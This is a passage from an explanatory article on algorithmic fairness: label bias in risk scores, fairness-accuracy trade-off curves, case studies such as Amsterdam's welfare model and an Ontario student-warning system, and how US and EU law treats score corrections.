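The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that models predicted cost equally well for Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have counted as a reliable measure under a conventional test of validity, and that the model would have passed. The model would also have passed a multicalibration check if the auditor had used cost as the outcome.

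Comparing several possible targets is more useful. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions using only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and reports that this sample is enough to find the least biased of the three. But even a count of conditions depends on diagnoses, so it may understate how ill Black patients are if they see doctors less often. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* therefore also uses laboratory results and blood pressure, which show how severe an illness is.

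### When the record is wrong

Biased records can make a correction seem to reduce accuracy when it actually improves it. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups fall ill, but doctors diagnose only two-thirds of the cases in one group. The files contain no other information, so everyone in that group gets the same score.

| Score | Average squared error, judged by diagnoses | Average squared error, judged by illness |
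| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The correct score is 0.3, but an analyst who has only the diagnoses would report that raising scores from 0.2 to 0.3 makes them less accurate. Multicalibration would move the scores back to 0.2.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding information can make this worse when scores predict arrest in place of crime. Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. Two people, one from each neighbourhood, have been arrested twice, which suggests that the first committed about four offences and the second about eight. Suppose also that the average is four, and that people's later offending tends to move halfway back towards it. On average, the first person will then commit about four more offences and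 be arrested twice, while the second will commit about six and be arrested 1.5 times. A score that includes neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, but it will therefore rank them as the higher risk even though the second is expected to commit more offences.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a developer should leave out an input if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with the recorded outcome in one direction and the true outcome in the other. More information still helps if errors in the record are purely random. Because nobody observes the true outcome, they had to simulate who went on to offend when they tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests. Whether neighbourhood improved the score depended on their assumptions. The choice of inputs therefore depends partly on a theory of how the police make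 arrests, which the arrest data can't confirm.

Treatment can distort records too. Suppose a score correctly gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of dying without treatment, doctors treat them because of their scores, and treatment halves the risk. Ten die instead of 20, so the score appears to be twice as high as it should be. An automatic correction would lower it to 10%, and the next patients like them might go untreated. Neher and Wolfson avoid this by using untreated patients with similar records to estimate what would have happened without treatment. Their estimate is reliable if they correctly model either the risk of untreated patients or doctors' decisions about whom to treat. But if doctors treat everyone in a subgroup, there are no untreated patients in that subgroup to learn from.

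## Measuring the price of a correction

A correction that doesn't come from better data or a better target usually makes scores less accurate than those from the best available rule, but the organisation may not have been using that rule. A trade-off curve separates the comparison with the best available rule from the comparison with the rule the organisation was using.

### The trade-off curve

One rule dominates another if it is at least as accurate, has at least as small a gap between groups, and does strictly better on one of the two. The trade-off curve consists of the rules that no other rule dominates. A lender whose rule lies inside the curve can improve accuracy or narrow the gap without worsening the other, until its rule reaches the curve.

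For the invented lender, let accuracy be the share of applicants about whom it decides correctly, by approving those who repay and refusing those who default. Let the gap be the difference in approval rates. A single cut-off of 0.5 is right 80% of the time and leaves a gap of 30 points. To narrow the gap by one point, the lender must refuse a strong applicant in A (one who scores 0.8) or approve a weak one in B (one who scores 0.2). Either change replaces a decision that has an 80% chance of being right with one that has a 20% chance. That costs 0.6 correct decisions, or 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, so the curve is a straight line:

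accuracy = 71% + 0.3 × gap in points

| Rule | Gap | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single cut-off | 30 points | 80% |
| Refuse 15 strong applicants in A | 15 points | 75.5% |
| Equal approval rates | 0 | 71% |
| Approve half of all strong applicants by lottery | 15 points | 69.5% |

The last rule lies well inside the curve. A lender using it could switch to a rule that closes the gap completely and makes fewer mistakes. But if the lender couldn't use group membership, the lottery would be the most accurate way to narrow the gap to 15 points with its present files. Whether a rule is wasteful therefore depends on which alternatives are allowed.

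The curve also leaves out a lot, including how many loans the lender makes. Approving the best 20, 35 or 50 applicants from each group gives the same accuracy of 71% and a gap of zero, although the lender makes 40 loans in the first case and 100 in the last.

Curves for real populations usually bend, because people's chances vary more. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, prove that relaxing a limit on the gap in approval rates regains accuracy equal to

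average over everyone of |2p − 1|, counting only people whose decision changes

where p is a person's chance of the outcome. An applicant with a chance of 0.8 or 0.2 adds 0.6 to the sum, but one with a chance of 0.55 adds only 0.1. If the 30 applicants whose decisions change had chances of 0.55 and 0.45, equal approval rates would cost the lender 1.5 points of accuracy instead of 9.

### Which rules lie on the curve

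Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, consider every possible decision rule, including lotteries and rules that use group membership. They measure fairness by comparing the average benefit that decisions bring to each group, a measure that includes approval rates, true positive rates and predictive value as special cases. They prove that every rule on the fairness-performance curve ranks people by their true chance of the outcome and applies a single cut-off within each group.

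The proof uses an exchange argument. If a group's rule is not a cut-off, the lender can shift approvals among the group's members to raise its profit without changing the group's average benefit. The fairness measure depends only on group averages, so it does not change, and the original rule cannot have been on the curve. This holds however the developer builds the system, so repairing the data, adding a penalty to training or adjusting the finished scores can at best produce the same cut-offs.

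A cut-off on the curve can also be a maximum, as Baumann and colleagues had found for equal predictive value. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a treatment that saves sick patients and harms healthy ones. A maximum can also arise with loans. Suppose the borrower and the lender each gain 1 when a loan is repaid, and a default costs the borrower 1 and the lender 0.5. With a single cut-off, the average benefit is 0.30 per applicant in A and 0.12 in B. The lender cannot raise B's average, because all B's strong applicants already have loans. The cheapest way to equalise the averages is to lend to 30 weak applicants in A, which costs the lender 6 units and leaves those borrowers worse off on average. Refusing 30 strong applicants in A would cost it 21. If a lender had approved everyone in a group and still needed to lower the group's average benefit, it would start refusing the best applicants,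 and the cut-off would become a maximum.

A rule can therefore be on the curve and still be bad. That happens here because the chosen fairness measure improves as much when A is harmed as when B is helped. Wilms and Heitz's theorem also covers measures that depend only on the worst-off group, and under such a measure the lender would keep its single cut-off.

They tested their approach on census data, predicting who earns more than $50,000. They trained a simple model on 5,000 people, tried 10,000 pairs of cut-offs on 40,222 others, and compared the best pairs with an existing method that builds fairness into training. Their curve of accuracy against the gap between groups was clearly better throughout. Only their rules used group membership, which could explain part of the advantage, but not at the most accurate point, where both groups have the same cut-off. The older method lost accuracy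 there because it approved some people below the cut-off and refused some above it. When the gap had to be small, it roughly imitated separate cut-offs without using group membership.

The theorem applies to one fairness measure at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds. It also assumes the recorded information is fixed, and better information moves the curve. With the job records from earlier, the lender could equalise approval rates by approving 30 of B's weak applicants with steady jobs, who repay 30% of the time. Accuracy would then fall to 74% instead of 71%.

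### Estimating the curve

An auditor may want to know how far a system is from the curve without building a better system. Wilms and Heitz point out that the auditor needs only the distribution of true chances in each group, not each person's chance.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, turn this idea into a method that needs a list of probabilities and group labels, with no other data about the people. Without a fairness requirement, the lowest possible error rate is the average of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. That is 20% for the lender. For equal approval rates, the best cut-offs are

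½ ± λ / (2 × group's share of the population)

with a plus for the group that the unconstrained rule approves more often and a minus for the other. The method tries different values of λ, records the error and the gap for each, and so traces the curve.

The formula moves the cut-off further for a small group than for a large one, because one extra approval changes a small group's rate much more. If the less approved group is 10% of the population and λ is 0.05, its cut-off falls to 0.25 while the majority's rises only to 0.53. The most accurate correction therefore makes its riskiest changes in the small group.

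Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, if the probabilities are correct and spread smoothly, without many people sharing one value. The invented population doesn't meet the second condition. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the estimated error rate is within one percentage point of the true rate requires about 860,000 people for one step alone, although this is a worst case. The proofs cover each value of λ separately, not the whole curve that the search produces.

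Sharma and colleagues tested the estimated curve on simulated data, images labelled by many people, and the census incomes. It showed lower error than the fairness methods they compared it with, except MIFPO, whose curve for approval rates was lower still, and it varied least over five runs. They explain that MIFPO calculates a bound that real models may not be able to reach, so a system far from that bound isn't necessarily losing more accuracy than it has to.

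Incorrect probabilities are a bigger practical problem. The probabilities for the census data came from a model, and the guarantees don't cover such estimates. If a model gave the lender's applicants chances of 0.9 and 0.1 when the true chances were 0.8 and 0.2, the method would give a minimum error rate of 10% instead of 20%, so an auditor should check the model's calibration before using the method.

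### Why the same correction has several prices

The measure of accuracy can change the answer completely. Suppose the lender makes 70 loans and moves from a single cut-off to equal approval rates:

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC of the scores | 0.78 | 0.78 | None |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 71% | −9 points |
| Repaid loans | 56 | 47 | −16% |
| Profit, if a default costs what a repaid loan earns | 42 | 24 | −43% |
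| Profit, if a default costs twice as much | 28 | 1 | −96% |

The loss also depends on the measure of disparity. If the lender only had to raise the impact ratio to 0.8, it would approve about 39 people in A and 31 in B, and lose 6.7 repayments instead of 9.

A correction can also appear to cause no loss or a large one, depending on the baseline. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. None of the models used sensitive characteristics. The impact ratio below is for a subgroup that Alcarva defined by ethnicity and social position.

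| Model | AUC | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Neural network with adversarial training | 0.765 | 0.84 |

A bank that replaced its logistic regression with the corrected neural network would improve on both measures, but one already using the plain neural network would lose 2.7 AUC points by switching to the corrected version. Reweighting raised the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 1.1 points, which means the model ranked about one more pair in 100 in the wrong order. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off is weaker than people assume.

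That is fair for ranking, but the probabilities themselves look poor. The logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.162, worse than the 0.129 it would have scored by giving every applicant the average default rate of 15.2%. A bank could not safely use those probabilities to set interest rates, and the loss in AUC from a correction does not show whether the correction made the probabilities better or worse.

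Even with all 20,000 applications as test data, sampling error would give an AUC of 0.734 a margin of about one point either way. Comparing two models on the same applicants is more precise, but a difference of 1.1 points is still small enough that it should be reported with its own margin of error.

### Four programmes with limited places

The best evidence for cheap corrections comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They worked with three governments and one public dataset:

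- Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, had to choose which of 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties to inspect first.
- El Salvador wanted to find the 10,000 students most likely to drop out, from about 300,000 in one region.
- A hypothetical programme would help 1,000 teachers' appeals on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.

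In each case, the researchers measured accuracy by the share of selected cases that had the problem, and fairness by whether the programme reached the same share of those in need in each group. Before correction, the disparities were large. In Kansas, the models reached White people in need at a rate 40% to 100% higher than that for Black people in need. The researchers then set a separate cut-off for each group using data from one period and tested the cut-offs on a later period, as a real agency would have to.

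The cut-offs removed most of the disparity, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings. None of the changes was statistically significant. That alone would be weak evidence with only a few time periods to compare, but the changes were also tiny. In one Kansas test of many models, the average loss was 0.06 percentage points, or about a third of a person on a list of 500.

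Small group sizes caused more problems. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the Kansas data, and their results varied more from one period to the next. Choosing the best model separately for each group gave worse results for them, probably because a model can look good on a small group by luck. When the researchers resampled the data to increase the Hispanic share, the problem faded once that share passed 20%.

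Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why the correction reduced accuracy so little. A programme with few places selects only people at high risk, so those just above and just below the cut-off are nearly equally likely to need help. The models also predicted well enough in every group. They expect larger losses where places are plentiful or where the files contain much less useful information about one group. The first prediction fits the larger losses estimated for Broward County, though that study also equalised a different measure. But in Kansas, changing the length of the list made no difference over the range the researchers tried.

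### A warning system for students

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied an Ontario college that buys its predictions from a vendor and cannot change the model. The system predicts at enrolment which students will complete their programmes, and advisers contact those predicted not to. The researchers built a replica of the система from 168,550 student records, applied six corrections to its results, and tested the corrections on 42,138 students.

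Two corrections helped the wrong group because the researchers' implementations treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. There were fewer international students than domestic students, but the model already predicted success for 92% of international students, compared with 76% of domestic students.

| Correction | Gap in predicted success | Struggling international students missed | Struggling domestic students missed |
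| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 points | 56% | 44% |
| Reject option (changes uncertain predictions) | 21 points | 58% | 38% |
| Bias mitigation (changes predictions that seem to depend on group) | 20 points | 77% | 44% |

"Missed" students did not complete, but the system had predicted that they would succeed, so no adviser contacted them. The supposedly favourable prediction therefore harms a student in difficulty. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the published rates imply that about 580 of these students did not complete. Overall accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

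McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, this time favouring whichever group had the lower rate of predicted success. The reject option cut the gap to 8.6 points but missed 50% of struggling domestic students. Bias mitigation changed nothing because the researchers' version could correct only a minority.

Other corrections met their targets but would be useless to an adviser. One nearly equalised true positive rates for men and women by predicting that almost everyone would succeed, so it missed 84% of struggling women and 73% of struggling men. Another equalised predicted success by flagging about half of all students. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact 100 people in the first weeks of term.

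The researchers call this fairness theatre because the figures on a dashboard converge while the errors that students face stay the same or get worse. They tested a replica, so the exact rates may not apply to the vendor's system. The two misdirected corrections also reflect a poor choice in the code more than a general rule about fairness. But a college that saw only the accuracy figure could easily have missed the mistake.

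### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam had much more control over its system. The city built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics that excluded gender, nationality and age, according to MIT Technology Review's account, also published by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Applicants under investigation may have to hand over bank records or accept an unannounced home visit, so the city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

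Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. The city chose the second measure. It also found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

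To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among applicants who deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse among applicants who didn't deserve investigation. On past applications, this almost removed the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups. However, it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and full-time parents fared worse relative to other applicants than they had before.

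From June to August 2023, the model screened real applications. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It led to more investigations but did not find problems noticeably more often than caseworkers had. The city ended the experiment, which had cost hundreds of thousands of euros, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

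The reversal doesn't prove that reweighting caused the new biases. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model had learned from a very different population. The cut-off was probably also too low, although that would not explain why the bias changed direction. The pilot lasted three months, and Lighthouse Reports had to rely on totals that the city calculated and could not always reproduce. The pilot does show that a correction measured on old cases may not hold for new ones. Rodolfa and colleagues' corrections did hold on later data, but their models were not trained on such a skewed sample.

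### Small averages and large individual losses

The impossibility theorems are consistent with the negligible losses that Rodolfa and colleagues found. The theorems concern several measures at once and don't establish how much equalising one reduces accuracy. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised only the true positive rate and left the other measures free to differ.

When the number of places is fixed, the cost is simple to calculate:

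people in need no longer reached = places that change hands × average difference in chance

For the lender's move to equal approval rates, this gives 15 × 0.6 = 9 lost repayments. If an outreach programme moves 50 of its 500 places from people with a 55% chance of returning to jail to people with a 53% chance, it reaches one fewer person who would have returned. Its accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points. The average losses from the aptitude test's within-group scores and the clinical scores that ignored race were also small.

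The 50 people who lose their places, however, lose the service entirely. About 27 of them would have gone back to jail, and they now get no outreach. About 26 others who would also have gone back to jail now get it. This exchange doesn't waste resources, but it takes the service from some people and gives it to others, and the accuracy figure doesn't show who loses or who gains.

Counting changed decisions would reveal the transfer. In the Ontario study, two corrections for gender kept accuracy within half a point of its original value, but one changed no predictions and the other changed 1,688.

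## Which corrections the law permits

Several of the most accurate corrections give people with the same record different scores or cut-offs depending on their group. Since 1991, American law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or cut-offs by race or sex. Yet under the same law, an employer can be liable for using a test that is scored the same way for everyone, if members of one group are selected less often as a result and the employer has no good reason for using the test.

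### Unequal treatment and unequal results

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 has rules on both disparate treatment and disparate impact in employment. The official text, the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Such a refusal is disparate treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another.

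The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and a passing score on an intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that they were unlawful even if the company had not intended to discriminate.

In 1991, Congress wrote the procedure for such claims into the statute:

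1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the person complaining can win by showing that an alternative practice would serve the employer with less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

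An employer can justify unequal results by showing that a test predicts job performance, but the statute doesn't allow this defence, known as business necessity, for intentional discrimination.

### The ban on adjusting test scores

Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended within-group scoring of the federal aptitude test. It prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

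The ban has no exception for adjustments that make a test more accurate. Suppose 90% of high scorers in one racial group would do a job well, but only 55% of high scorers in another. An employer that recalibrated the scores by race would predict performance better but would still break the law, as would an employer that added points to equalise the groups' average scores.

Section 106 also prohibits employers from narrowing a gap in selection rates by taking the best candidates from each group. Lipton and colleagues proved that no group-blind rule is more accurate than this method at given selection rates. An employer that wants a smaller gap must therefore use a less accurate method or find better information.

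The section does not define "employment related tests", so lawyers could dispute whether it covers a model that scores CVs. The omission is less important because Title VII separately forbids making race or sex a motivating factor in any employment practice.

### The New Haven firefighters

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 White candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were all White. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. A group of White and Hispanic firefighters then sued.

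The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), holding that discarding the exam results because of their racial pattern was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Black pass rate was 54% of the White rate, below the four-fifths threshold, but that satisfied only the first of the three steps. The city had no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

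One suggested alternative was banding, which treats candidates with similar scores as tied. The Court said the city would have violated section 106 if, after seeing the results, it had introduced bands to make minority scores look higher. But the Court also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

This distinction between designing a test and altering its results gives a rough guide to the corrections:

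| Correction | Position for an American employer |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling scores within racial groups or by sex | Barred |
| Separate cut-offs or lotteries by race or sex | Barred |
| Using race or sex in the score, or recalibrating by it | Barred, even if predictions improve |
| Discarding results because of their racial pattern | Barred without a strong basis in evidence |
| Training a group-blind model with a fairness penalty | Disputed |
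| Choosing a better target or more relevant inputs for everyone | Generally open |
| Measuring results by group | Open |

The fairness penalty is the hardest case. The finished model gives two people with identical files the same score, but the developer used race or sex to choose its settings. Developers can point out that they finish the model before anyone applies, which *Ricci* seems to allow. But *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, treats even a race-neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, a penalty on the gap between racial groups would be unlawful, while a change made only to predict performance better would not.

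### Less discriminatory alternatives

The third step of a disparate impact case concerns less discriminatory alternatives. For a scoring system, such an alternative could be a model that predicts about as well with a smaller disparity between groups.

For example, suppose the same principles apply to the invented lender, which gains 3 units on a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default, and so approves anyone with more than a 25% chance of repaying. It could add job records to its model, with or without group membership.

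| Model | Approved in A | Approved in B | Lower approval rate / higher rate | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing files | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 154 |
| Job records, group-blind | 75 | 60 | 0.80 | 157 |
| Job records, group-aware | 50 | 60 | 0.83 | 162 |

The group-blind model with job records is a less discriminatory alternative. It earns slightly more because people with weak records and steady jobs repay 26% of the time overall, just enough to make lending to them profitable. The group-aware model earns the most, but it approves these people in group B and refuses them in group A. If A and B were racial groups, that would be disparate treatment.

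Whether the lender would have to switch depends on what counts as equally good. The Office of Legal Counsel wants the challenger to prove that an alternative is equally effective, including in cost. If the job records cost more than 3 units to collect, the lender could refuse to use them.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine how far such a search can go. The first difficulty they identify is that anyone who already knows the outcomes can almost always find a rule that would have been as accurate with less disparity. For the lender, such a rule could pick out the 16 weak applicants in B who repaid, but it would be useless for new applicants. Both sides therefore need to test alternatives on cases not used to build them. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no formula can settle what counts as an alternative, and that courts will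 also need a standard of reasonableness.

Even perfect predictions would leave the lender with an 18-point gap in approval rates. Each wrong decision can narrow that gap by at most one point, so any alternative with equal approval rates would make at least 18 mistakes among 200 applicants and be at most 91% accurate.

Finding the model with the least disparity at a given level of performance can also take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case. Laufer and colleagues don't think this excuses firms from looking, because simple searches often find improvements. They also warn that an alternative that meets a firm's needs can still harm its customers. In the lender's case, 48 of the 65 extra borrowers default.

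Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a more exact search in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. It looks for the simple linear model with the smallest disparity that meets fixed limits on errors. The method either returns a better model or certifies that none exists. The certificate can help a lender defend its model, but it covers only linear models using the same data, so a different kind of model or a new input, such as job records, could still do better.

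Any search for the alternatives that the statute tells courts to consider has to compare results by group. If that comparison alone were disparate treatment, nobody could lawfully identify those alternatives. This is a good reason to allow the comparison, but it doesn't settle whether an employer may choose a model because its racial gap is smaller.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

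In April 2024, nine federal departments and agencies said in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* that existing civil rights laws apply to automated systems. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had already issued guidance on how software could cause disparate impact.

President Trump reversed this policy in Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025. The order aimed to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

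On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective July 21, that ended disparate impact liability under its regulation for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had included this standard, known as the effects test, since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The rule also limits programmes that offer credit to disadvantaged groups on special terms, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

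The rule does not permit lenders to set different cut-offs by race, because the ban on disparate treatment remains. The Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that mortgage lenders also still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and most car loans, and it does not alter state laws.

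For employment, the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on June 9, 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's approach was unconstitutional because it pressed employers to make decisions by race. It reads Title VII as reaching only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it would change each step of a claim:

- The challenger must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors.
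- Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary.
- The challenger must prove that an alternative is equally effective, and loses if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

The second change would greatly reduce the pressure to check whether a score works. In 1978, the EEOC and other agencies adopted guidelines that tell employers to validate a selection procedure that has an adverse impact, for example with a study showing that it correlates with job performance. The opinion objects that the guidelines list 34 essential documentation items for such a study.

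Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, defends the older reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the law forbids only unjustified impact, so an employer may use a job-related AI screening tool if no less discriminatory alternative exists. She cites a trucking company that rejected women because of a test it couldn't show was related to the job, even though many of them had already done the work successfully. In such a case, requiring evidence that the test is valid helps the group and makes judgements about individuals more accurate.

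The opinion has a point about incentives, since New Haven did discard its exam for fear of a lawsuit. But its presumption that tests are job-related is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires the employer to demonstrate that they are. The opinion relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting districts, and Burrows objects that the case has little bearing on hiring.

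The opinion does not change the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and that private plaintiffs can still sue. The EEOC has begun to withdraw its rules. On July 6, 2026, it rescinded its guidelines on affirmative action, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Its agenda that month projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, that would rescind its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines. Ogletree Deakins explains that employers would still have to prove that a test is job-related, but would lose the accepted method of proving it.

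Disparities may also become harder to detect. In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Employers could still keep such data themselves, and they need it to calculate an impact ratio.

### What the states enforce

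In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate impact liability remains lawful and enforceable, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes or state law. The guidance creates no new obligations, but the attorneys general use it to tell companies that their states intend to keep enforcing the existing ones.

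A company that hires across the country therefore faces less risk from federal agencies, but applicants can still sue it and states can still investigate it. It can't reduce that risk by adjusting test scores for race, since section 106 still applies everywhere. Its safest course is to keep evidence that its scores predict job performance and to look for more relevant inputs it can use for everyone.

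### The European Union

European law also distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. In insurance, equal treatment of men and women takes priority over accurate pricing of risk. Directive 2004/113/EC bars insurers from charging men and women different premiums because of their sex. It originally let countries make exceptions where data showed that sex strongly affected risk, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down that provision in the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, with effect from December 21, 2012.

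Suppose men and women each make up half of an insurer's customers, and men's claims average €600 and women's €400. If nothing else in their files predicts claims, the insurer must charge everyone €500 to cover claims. This covers the total, but it is €100 too low for the average man and €100 too high for the average woman. The European Commission's guidelines allow insurers to use other factors that correlate with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, if they affect risk in their own right. Using such factors can recover some of the lost accuracy.

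The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 deals with how developers build and test scores. It classes systems for hiring, credit scoring and pricing life or health insurance as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to prevent and reduce them. The Act does not specify whether to measure fairness by calibration, equal error rates or equal selection rates, or how large a gap is acceptable.

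Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, that European privacy law normally restricts. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission doesn't override the ban on direct discrimination, so a lender can't rely on it to set separate cut-offs by ethnicity.

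Under the Act, most duties on high-risk systems were set to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed letting developers of other AI systems use sensitive data to look for bias, under similar safeguards.
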